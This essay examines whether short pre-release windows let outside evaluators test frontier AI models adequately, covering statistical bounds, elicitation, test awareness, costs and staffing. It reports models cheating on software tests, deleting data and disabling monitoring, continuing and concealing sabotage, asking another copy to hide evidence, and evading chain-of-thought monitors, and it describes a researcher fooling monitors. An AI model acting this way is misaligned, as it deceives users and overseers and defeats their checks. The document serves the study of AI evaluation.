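The timing of Astra suggests that this was possible in principle. On 7 August, OpenAI said that the results of preliminary evaluations were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level. It therefore had a version worth testing 19 weekdays before the day of release, counting 7 August itself. An outside evaluator who had started then would have come within a day of the EU's norm. The early version may have differed a lot from the final one, particularly in its safeguards, which OpenAI was still strengthening.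 This matters more for tests of refusals than for tests of capabilities.

A third reason is automation, which OpenAI cited in 2025 to defend its shorter schedule and which is a stronger argument now. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to running about 2,800 of them for three days. The company's searches, which could draw on the model's hidden reasoning and internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that OpenAI then worked to block. The four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI gives no dates for either effort, so the firms may have tested a version it had already repaired. Still, an outside team with a few days could hardly have matched OpenAI's search.

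Automated tests still need people to check them. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts of one biology test, they found that some interim checkpoints had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable's name, which contributed to their decision to retire the test. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The error mattered little for safety, but it shows that a faulty result can get past a large company's checks and into a system card.

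Outsiders most often attribute the short windows to competition, but neither company has confirmed this for these models. Competitive pressure can't have been overwhelming in Astra's case, because OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It did not use those weeks to give evaluators a longer window, at least in the case of SecureBio and Apollo.

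thezvi argued that releasing GPT-5.6 Sol as quickly as possible would probably make the world safer from cyberattacks if its safeguards worked well enough that the model helped defenders much more than attackers. Defenders could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability, so each week of testing, though useful, would delay that work. But the argument depends on the safeguards working, and outside evaluators need time partly to find out whether they do. A developer can also give trusted defenders early access while the tests continue, as OpenAI did to some extent with Sol.

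## What a short evaluation can and cannot establish

A short testing window weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. An evaluator who sees a model break into a well-defended system once knows that it can. If the model fails for a week, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt, tools or settings. The failure is evidence that the ability is absent only to the extent that the search was thorough.

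The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that Sol found some in widely used systems, including one that let people with read-only access to a database change and delete its data. A longer test isn't needed to establish that Sol can find such flaws. Sol also solved none of the nine hardest challenges, but this is much weaker evidence that it can't solve challenges of that kind. A model that could solve a quarter of them would still fail all nine in a random set about 7.5% of the time.

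An apparent success can also mislead evaluators who haven't read the transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Agents found online write-ups containing the exact answers, so their success in those runs doesn't show that they could hack.

### How much a clean record rules out

Evaluators usually want to know how often an unwanted behaviour happens. If a model shows the behaviour in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without it, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

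The table uses a hypothetical team to show the effect of extra days. Its four reviewers each have six useful hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each transcript, so together they read 48 transcripts a day. The last column gives the chance that they see nothing wrong even though the model misbehaves once in every 400 runs.

| Working days | Transcripts read | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of missing a 1-in-400 behaviour |
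|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 6% | 89% |
| 4 | 192 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 20 | 960 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 25 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 5% |

One in 400 is a realistic rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI simulated how Sol would handle coding tasks from OpenAI staff, and in about 0.25% of them Sol did something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling monitoring systems. The imaginary reviewers would more likely than not miss this behaviour in four days, and would probably see it in 20.

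Even a model within the 20-day bound could do a lot of harm in a popular product. If it misbehaved in 0.3% of a million daily runs, it would do so about 3,000 times a day.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, but evaluators often write a few scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose the 192 transcripts came from 12 scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way in each scenario. The reviewers would effectively have 12 observations, and the upper bound would be about 22%. Reading 960 transcripts from the same 12 scenarios would leave the bound at 22%. Real runs are rarely this uniform, but an evaluator with extra days should probably spend many of them writing new scenarios.

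Reviewers also miss some bad events. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 3.1% after four days and 0.6% after 20 days. Software can read more transcripts, which makes n much larger, but it may miss the same kind of event every time.

The most serious problem is that the bound applies only to the conditions tested. Apollo ran GPT-6 Astra 20,000 times with a prompt explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do and found no falsification, which put the upper bound at 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified data at more than ten times that rate. An evaluator who had tried only the first prompt would have had a very precise answer that didn't hold for a slightly different one.

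Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. More time helps if evaluators use it to test more settings, but users will always find some that nobody tested.

### How results change with effort

Better elicitation can greatly raise a model's score. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples from hacking tests. On a popular set of puzzles, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o, and another team reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. In a test by Meta, models exploited one common type of memory error in 5% of cases. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, raised this to 100% with straightforward changes to the harness.

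Five weeks is 25 business days, so the first of these teams would not have finished even within the EU's norm of 20. These cases involve older models, and Petrov and Volkov chose them to show that evaluations can greatly underestimate AI, so the cases aren't typical.

The amount of computing an evaluator allows also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK institute, tested six models on five standard tests with much larger computing limits than usual. It counted the tokens each model used and compared the model's scores at the usual and larger limits.

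| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
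| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Still, a low limit can badly understate some abilities and barely affect others, and an evaluator may not know in advance which kind it is testing. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while newer ones generally kept going. McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving as they approached a limit of 50 million tokens, so the most they could do remains unknown.

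Average scores also rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test, when the researchers let models submit further answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 if it wasn't. This matters particularly for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. An evaluator who allows only one attempt, with no feedback, is therefore testing a weaker attacker than a real one.

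A larger limit mostly requires money and a decision to change the default. It doesn't necessarily require a much longer window, since an evaluator can run many tasks at once. Finding a good harness takes more human effort, and evaluators can't assume that newer models will need less of it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared harnesses on a test of general assistant tasks and found that the gap between poor and good elicitation doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. Among Anthropic's models, the gap grew on the harder tasks.

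*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, results varied much more with the elicitation method than with the model version. An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's harness may therefore miss a large improvement. With three or four days of access, the old harness may be the only practical choice.

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI calls its evaluations a "lower bound" on what the models might do. It says that better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that neither its own tests nor its partners' tests found.

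### Narrower tests, earlier versions and the developer's figures

An evaluator who runs short of time can test fewer things, as SecureBio did with Astra. The results may be sound for what was tested, but they don't cover the rest. The UK institute tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research. According to OpenAI, the institute found no confirmed sabotage when nothing had prompted the model to misbehave. When the institute placed Sol in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued it about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it did not tell the user. The institute asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because it had covered only a limited set of scenarios. The results show very little about sabotage in other kinds of work.

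Late changes to the model also reduce how much of the testing applies to the released version. If the imaginary reviewers had received the final checkpoint on the last of their four days, only 48 of their 192 clean transcripts would have come from the released model. The bound for that model would be about 6%, not 1.6%. The other 144 transcripts would count only if the earlier checkpoint was nearly identical to the final one, which was not the case for o1-preview.

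A model's behaviour can also change during training. On some of OpenAI's tests late in training, Sol wrote less about how it would be graded than it had earlier. An evaluator with only an early checkpoint might have overestimated how open the released model was about its test awareness.

Evaluators sometimes fill the gaps with the developer's own figures. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Such an assurance is useful because a developer has much more data than an outsider, but METR couldn't check it as it could check test results and transcripts. The more an evaluator depends on such information, the less independent its conclusion is, even if it fully discloses the source.

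### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of Sol, published on 26 June 2026, is a good test of whether more testing time would solve these problems. METR had access to the final version, a copy without guardrails, and the model's chain of thought. When it ran Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate a time horizon, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in its usual harness. Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the tasks ruled out.

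METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and success on long tasks largely determines the result. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
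| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

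The test suite also had only five tasks out of 228 that take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore far outside the range that METR can measure, even for a model that never cheats.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the independent evidence for it is much weaker than a sound time horizon estimate would have been. The scores came from the company that wanted to release the model, and a new model can exceed the trend, as o3 showed a year earlier when it exceeded METR's projections.

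METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With enough testing time, it could have clarified the rules, repaired faulty tasks and run them again. It would also need more long tasks that people have been timed on to estimate a time horizon much above 16 hours precisely, but it can prepare those without access to Sol.

Extra days of ordinary access wouldn't resolve METR's remaining concern. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved during internal use. This somewhat reassured METR, because if OpenAI had noticed and reported fairly overt misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR also gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use extensively and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

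The inference from cheating to power-seeking is somewhat weak. A model that cheats to finish a task may have no particular reason to hide it, while a model with a plan of its own would. METR recognises a similar problem, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

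When an evaluator finds no misbehaviour, the model may be behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour. The evaluator could tell which if it could see how the company trained the model, what the monitoring systems caught and how both changed between versions. METR says this can't happen in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because it "requires deep access to internal systems". An evaluator who spent 200 days sending prompts to the finished model would have much more data about its behaviour, but still wouldn't know whether training had taught the model to hide misbehaviour.

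### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is another problem that time alone doesn't remove, because more runs only measure more precisely how a model behaves in tests.

Suspecting a test made OpenAI's o3 model behave better, at least in the scenarios of one experiment. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it was being tested, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with standard access couldn't run this experiment because they can't rewrite the model's reasoning.

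How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it is suspicious in 6.5% of runs, its true rate is about 1.07%. If it is suspicious in half of runs, its true rate is 2%. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested in about half of runs. These calculations assume that suspicion arises at random. In practice, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave also tend to look like tests, so the distortion could be much larger.

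Measuring test awareness is difficult. Apollo found that Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. As Transformer points out, Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without writing about it. OpenAI's monitoring found slightly more reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight in Sol than in GPT-5.5, though this is a broader category than Apollo's. In the UK institute's two sabotage tests, Sol showed awareness of being evaluated in 3.2% and 9% of cases. Evaluators used different scenarios and definitions, so the figures don't show whether Sol was more aware than its predecessor.

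Evaluators who read a model's chain of thought may miss most cases in which it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model expressed such awareness in words only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns related to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

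Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need the same tools, including access to a model's internal states and to versions with suppressed test awareness. It thinks evaluators without them must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects their results. This is a rather strong general claim, because test awareness varies a lot between tests and matters less for some abilities than for deception. Apollo would also benefit from deeper access, but the evidence from Anthropic doesn't depend on Apollo's judgement. That evidence supports the narrower claim that a model may be aware of a test even if its chain of thought doesn't mention it.

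Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI has a new model continue earlier conversations and coding tasks, a method it calls deployment simulation. It found that the model hardly ever wrote about grading or oversight in its reasoning during these simulations. For coding tasks, it asked a model to pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated, and the model chose wrongly 42% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. Outside evaluators would need a developer's private records to do this at the same scale, so access again limits them more than time does.

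Longer windows let evaluators rewrite scenarios that a model recognizes as tests, and Apollo wanted time for further experiments when it declined to assess Opus 4.6. But it isn't clear that rewriting will keep working as models get better at recognizing tests. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

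### What a short outside test can still add

A short test can still expose a problem, since one good example is enough to show that it exists. Outside evaluators also catch problems that a developer has missed, as SecureBio did with Sol's biology safeguards. METR's evaluation of Sol did not produce a reliable time horizon, but it showed that the 11.3-hour figure should not be treated as one.

Several evaluators can also check each other's findings and learn things that none could learn from its own results. Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in the UK institute's hacking tests, so its cheating wasn't limited to METR's tasks. However, GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat in 15% of samples, which suggests that Sol's unusually high rate in METR's evaluation may have been specific to METR's tasks.

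Outside specialists can sometimes get good results quickly. In March 2025, Palisade Research ran a 48-hour hacking competition for AI agents and human teams. It chose 20 challenges, expecting one of its own agents to solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four others solved 19 each. One of those four had taken about 500 hours to develop, another had taken 17, and a third was a standard coding agent with a suitable prompt.

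The extra work seems to have helped in a harder competition later that month. The agent built with 500 hours of work solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the standard coding agent solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software wasn't designed to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. A few hours of elicitation had been enough for the easier set, but an evaluator who used the same software for the harder one would have seriously underestimated what AI agents could do. Competitions like these bring in many teams, which can partly make up for a lack of time, but a developer could hardly give hundreds of strangers access to an unreleased model.

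Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks the evidence is now fairly strong that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A few days of testing one model could hardly support that conclusion, because it requires showing that a behavior is absent. Many short tests can provide stronger evidence if evaluators use different scenarios and methods, because the tests are then less likely to share blind spots.

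## Whether checking can keep pace with AI development

OpenAI released four flagship models between April and November 2026, roughly ten weeks apart. The norm for an evaluation in the EU's code of practice is 20 business days, or four weeks. An evaluator that worked only with OpenAI could therefore finish testing one model before the next arrived, but it would struggle to do the same for three developers. Stronger models also need longer tests.

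### How often new models arrive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into an index of ability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and a 20-business-day evaluation would take up 57% of that time.

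This count includes only releases that took the lead, so the total number of models to test was higher. OpenAI's release dates show more directly how long an evaluator has between flagship models.

| OpenAI flagship | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous one | Share taken by a four-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (limited preview) | 26 June | 64 | 44% |
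| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 | 37% |

The 49 days are counted from the release of GPT-5.4, which Epoch AI dates to 5 March. The previous gap, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, was 84 days. So OpenAI was releasing flagship models quickly throughout the year, but the intervals were not getting steadily shorter.

### What one small team can cover

Suppose a team tests one model at a time, spends 20 business days on each and takes no holidays. The last three intervals in the table average 69 days, or about 50 weekdays. At that rate, one developer's releases would take up 40% of the team's time, two developers' would take up 81%, and three developers' would require 121%. With two developers, the team would have about a fifth of its time left for building new tests, negotiating contracts and other work.

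This assumes that releases are evenly spaced, and they aren't. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements, lists eight models released in ten days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If an evaluator had tested each of these three for the 20 weekdays before its release, all three evaluations would have overlapped for 14 weekdays. The evaluator would have needed three teams during the overlap and far fewer people in a quieter month.

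Giving evaluators more time before release may not lead to much more testing, because a team working on three models has to divide its specialists among them. A bigger team doesn't help either if the developer provides access only at the last minute.

Retesting a model after a fix also takes time. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

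SecureBio had a better experience in the autumn. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it gives these dates:

- 26 October: SecureBio gets access.
- 30 October: it sends OpenAI preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it receives updated versions intended for launch.
- 13 November: it delivers its final report, four days before the release.

SecureBio had 15 weekdays with this model from first access to final report, compared with four business days with GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version of this model rarely refused requests for help getting past DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection. SecureBio probably found the fault in the first week, but it needed the later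 weeks to check the repair.

### Why stronger models cost more to test

An evaluation is most informative when the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. As models improve, evaluators need harder tasks to get this mix of results, and in software and hacking, harder tasks are usually longer.

METR and the UK institute both track how quickly the tasks AI models can complete are getting longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that its 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

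The UK institute measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The second estimate covers the period since late 2024 and assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is low for hacking tasks. Two newer models then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It is unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

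The table below applies each rate to a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours. It shows how long a comparably difficult task would be a year later, and how many hours of human work it would take to time three people on each of ten such tasks. Today that would take 480 hours.

| Doubling time | Task length after a year | Human work for 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK institute, November 2025) | 45 hours | 1,400 hours |
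| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 58 hours | 1,700 hours |
| 4.7 months (UK institute, February 2026) | 94 hours | 2,800 hours |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 275 hours | 8,200 hours |

The two organisations measure different tasks at different success rates, so this is only a rough guide to how costs could grow. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work in the last row would cost about $820,000, which a well-funded evaluator could pay. Finding the time would be harder, because someone working 40 hours a week would need almost seven weeks for one 275-hour task, about as long as the median model led Epoch AI's index. Evaluators can estimate human times instead of measuring them, as METR already does for most of its longest tasks, but this makes their results less reliable.

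Building the tests can take even longer. The UK institute spent five months on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, released 69 days later, solved the test in every run it finished.

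At the median cost, 12 attempts come to about $2,000, and an evaluator could run them all at once in a day or so. Building the test took five months, twice the gap between OpenAI's last two flagships. People who can design a hard enough test of this kind are scarce, and the institute now has to design another. It also says that its results show only the minimum the models can do.

Longer runs can also outlast an evaluation window. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models work on their own for weeks at a time and that the best had scored 56% by July. A two-week run would take up half of a 20-business-day window and would not have fitted into the time SecureBio or Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

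Someone then has to check what the model did, because a passing score isn't enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to look as if they had finished. At a median of 15 hours, the 12 attempts on Zero Energy amount to roughly 180 hours of activity to check.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. A system with tools has more sources of variation that affect the result than a single model does, and several agents working together have even more. An evaluator therefore needs more runs to get an equally precise answer, even if each run takes no longer than before.

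### How much AI speeds up development

Developers use AI to build AI. If this makes them much faster, evaluators will have less time to test each model. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise that work.

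Anthropic reported both figures about itself, and it used its own models to judge which work Claude led. Neither figure measures how fast the company works. A company whose model writes 80% of its code could be much faster, or its engineers could be spending the time they save reviewing that code. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. AI could still be speeding up the company's work considerably without doubling it.

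The evidence from other sources is also indirect. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This estimate measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much they benefit from them. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That rating describes the model's ability, and OpenAI's release intervals had not shortened by then.

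People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools made them faster. The tools have improved much since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to 2026. The trial has also become harder to repeat, because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. METR points out that this complicates any measure based on how long one task takes.

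Epoch AI's index suggests that progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

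Test costs can grow rapidly even while the index rises steadily, because the index and the time horizon use different scales. If each additional point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in task length, task length keeps doubling while the index rises in a straight line. Evaluators could therefore fall behind even if AI never makes development faster than it is now.

### What automation can shorten

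Evaluators can also use AI, and it already saves them time. It helps most with jobs where someone can cheaply check the answer.

Running tests is the easiest part of an evaluation to speed up. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. The UK institute has released optstop, a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. How many runs this saves, compared with using a fixed number for every task, depends on the model's success rate. An evaluator who wants to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points either way needs roughly 96 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only 35 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

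Automated searches can save much more human time. The scanner that Dubois and colleagues built to find refusals was right on 99% of the sample they checked. Suppose a scanner for misbehaviour were 99% accurate on both good and bad transcripts, and a model misbehaved in one run out of 400, or 25 out of 10,000. The scanner would flag nearly all 25 bad transcripts, along with about 100 harmless ones. At 30 minutes per transcript, a person could read everything it flagged in about 62 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000.

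The assumption of 99% accuracy is generous, because well-hidden deception is harder to recognise than a refusal. A scanner is also harder to check when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If the behaviour occurs once in 400 runs, a hand-labelled random sample of 400 runs would probably contain one example or none, too few to show how often the scanner misses it.

Agents could probably also help build tests. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program or looking for security flaws, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. An agent could plausibly set up the servers and software for a simulated company. But METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are skills that someone designing a hacking or deception test needs. An agent might also build a test that suits its own strengths,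 or leave a flaw that a similar model later exploits.

People still have to judge disputed runs, grade expert answers and say what the results mean for a release. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends combining fixed rules, language models and human graders, according to the UK institute's summary, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

These remaining jobs limit how much time automation can save. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days, with 12 spent on work that software can do and eight on human judgement. If tools made the software part ten times as fast, the whole evaluation would take a little over nine days. If they made that part instantaneous, the evaluation would still take eight. Halving the time is a large gain, but if testing time grows in proportion to task length, it offsets only one doubling of task length, which takes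 three to eight months at the rates above.

Evaluators can also save time by testing less. France's institute for AI evaluation advises teams with limited time and staff to first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then run light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal. This approach suits a minor update but is riskier for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which often recognised that it was being tested and so might show no signal in a light test.

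### Checking one model with another

Automated graders are language models, so an evaluator who uses one has to trust a second model to judge the first. Automated grading works well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A weak model can run a program and check its output, even if it couldn't have written the program. It can't easily tell whether a plan for an unfamiliar laboratory procedure would work. SecureBio's specialists weren't sure about Astra's best answer on DNA screening either.

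Using several graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two graders that each miss 10% of bad transcripts would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they always missed the same transcripts. Models from one developer share much of their training, and those from different developers often learn from similar text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Evaluators who compare the graders only with each other could mistake agreement for accuracy when the graders miss the same transcripts.

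The model under test may also hide what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought, at least in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that this makes the tests more misleading, so similar alignment scores for the two models are bad news. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since similar scores could also mean the models behave equally well.

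METR has tested how well such monitoring works. One of its researchers acted as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. It also found that the companies' monitoring systems, though uneven in quality, had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

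Models can usefully check other models as long as the model under test has to reason in readable words. The results for the two Astra models suggest that this safeguard may be weakening. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using a grader from a different developer, planting known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts, and having people read some of the transcripts that the grader passes. All three take time, and reading transcripts takes longer as runs get longer.

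### Whether more staff and money would be enough

Independent evaluation is a small field. METR had 20 employees soon after it became independent in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It has grown since, and in the spring of 2026 it reported hiring researchers, policy staff and a chief operating officer. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025.

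Governments have larger teams. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the AI Security Institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. That is about one every three and a half weeks, close to the pace of the imaginary team with its 20-business-day evaluations, but the institute may not have tested every system in full or before release.

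Evaluators ask for modest sums. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. The most expensive set of human baselines in the table above would take only about 5% of that total. But if tasks kept lengthening at METR's fastest rate for another year, the same 30 attempts would cost about $14 million.

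It is less clear who should fund evaluators. METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies and has a small contract with the European AI Office. SecureBio combines grants and government contracts with fees from licensing its tests to several developers. This gives it a steadier income, but the developers it assesses are also its customers.

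Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed that companies and governments pay into a common fund, so that developers don't pay their evaluators directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). A common fund could also pay for spare capacity, which evaluators need in months like November 2026 but no single developer has much reason to finance.

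More money would not immediately produce more specialists, because new staff need time to learn the work. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects that evaluators need to know, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Staff weren't SecureBio's only constraint, either. Even with the larger team, it got more time with GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI provided access earlier.

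The main argument that checking will fall further behind is that tests can take longer to build than developers take to release new models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and OpenAI released, within 75 days of each other, two models that could solve it. Developers also get each new model before evaluators do, so they can use it to speed up their own work while evaluators are still using the previous one. If models also get better at recognising tests and evading monitors, evaluators will need more human judgement for each result while having less time to provide it.

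Evaluators are more likely to catch up on routine tests of ability. These tests cost little to run, software can read most of the transcripts, and evaluators can reuse a good test on several developers' models. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller since GPT-4, so for many releases evaluators may only need to repeat existing tests and look closely at what has changed. They could cover these releases with a few more teams and earlier access. For new kinds of ability and for deception, they would have to start building tests well before the models that need them exist, which would require steady funding between releases.

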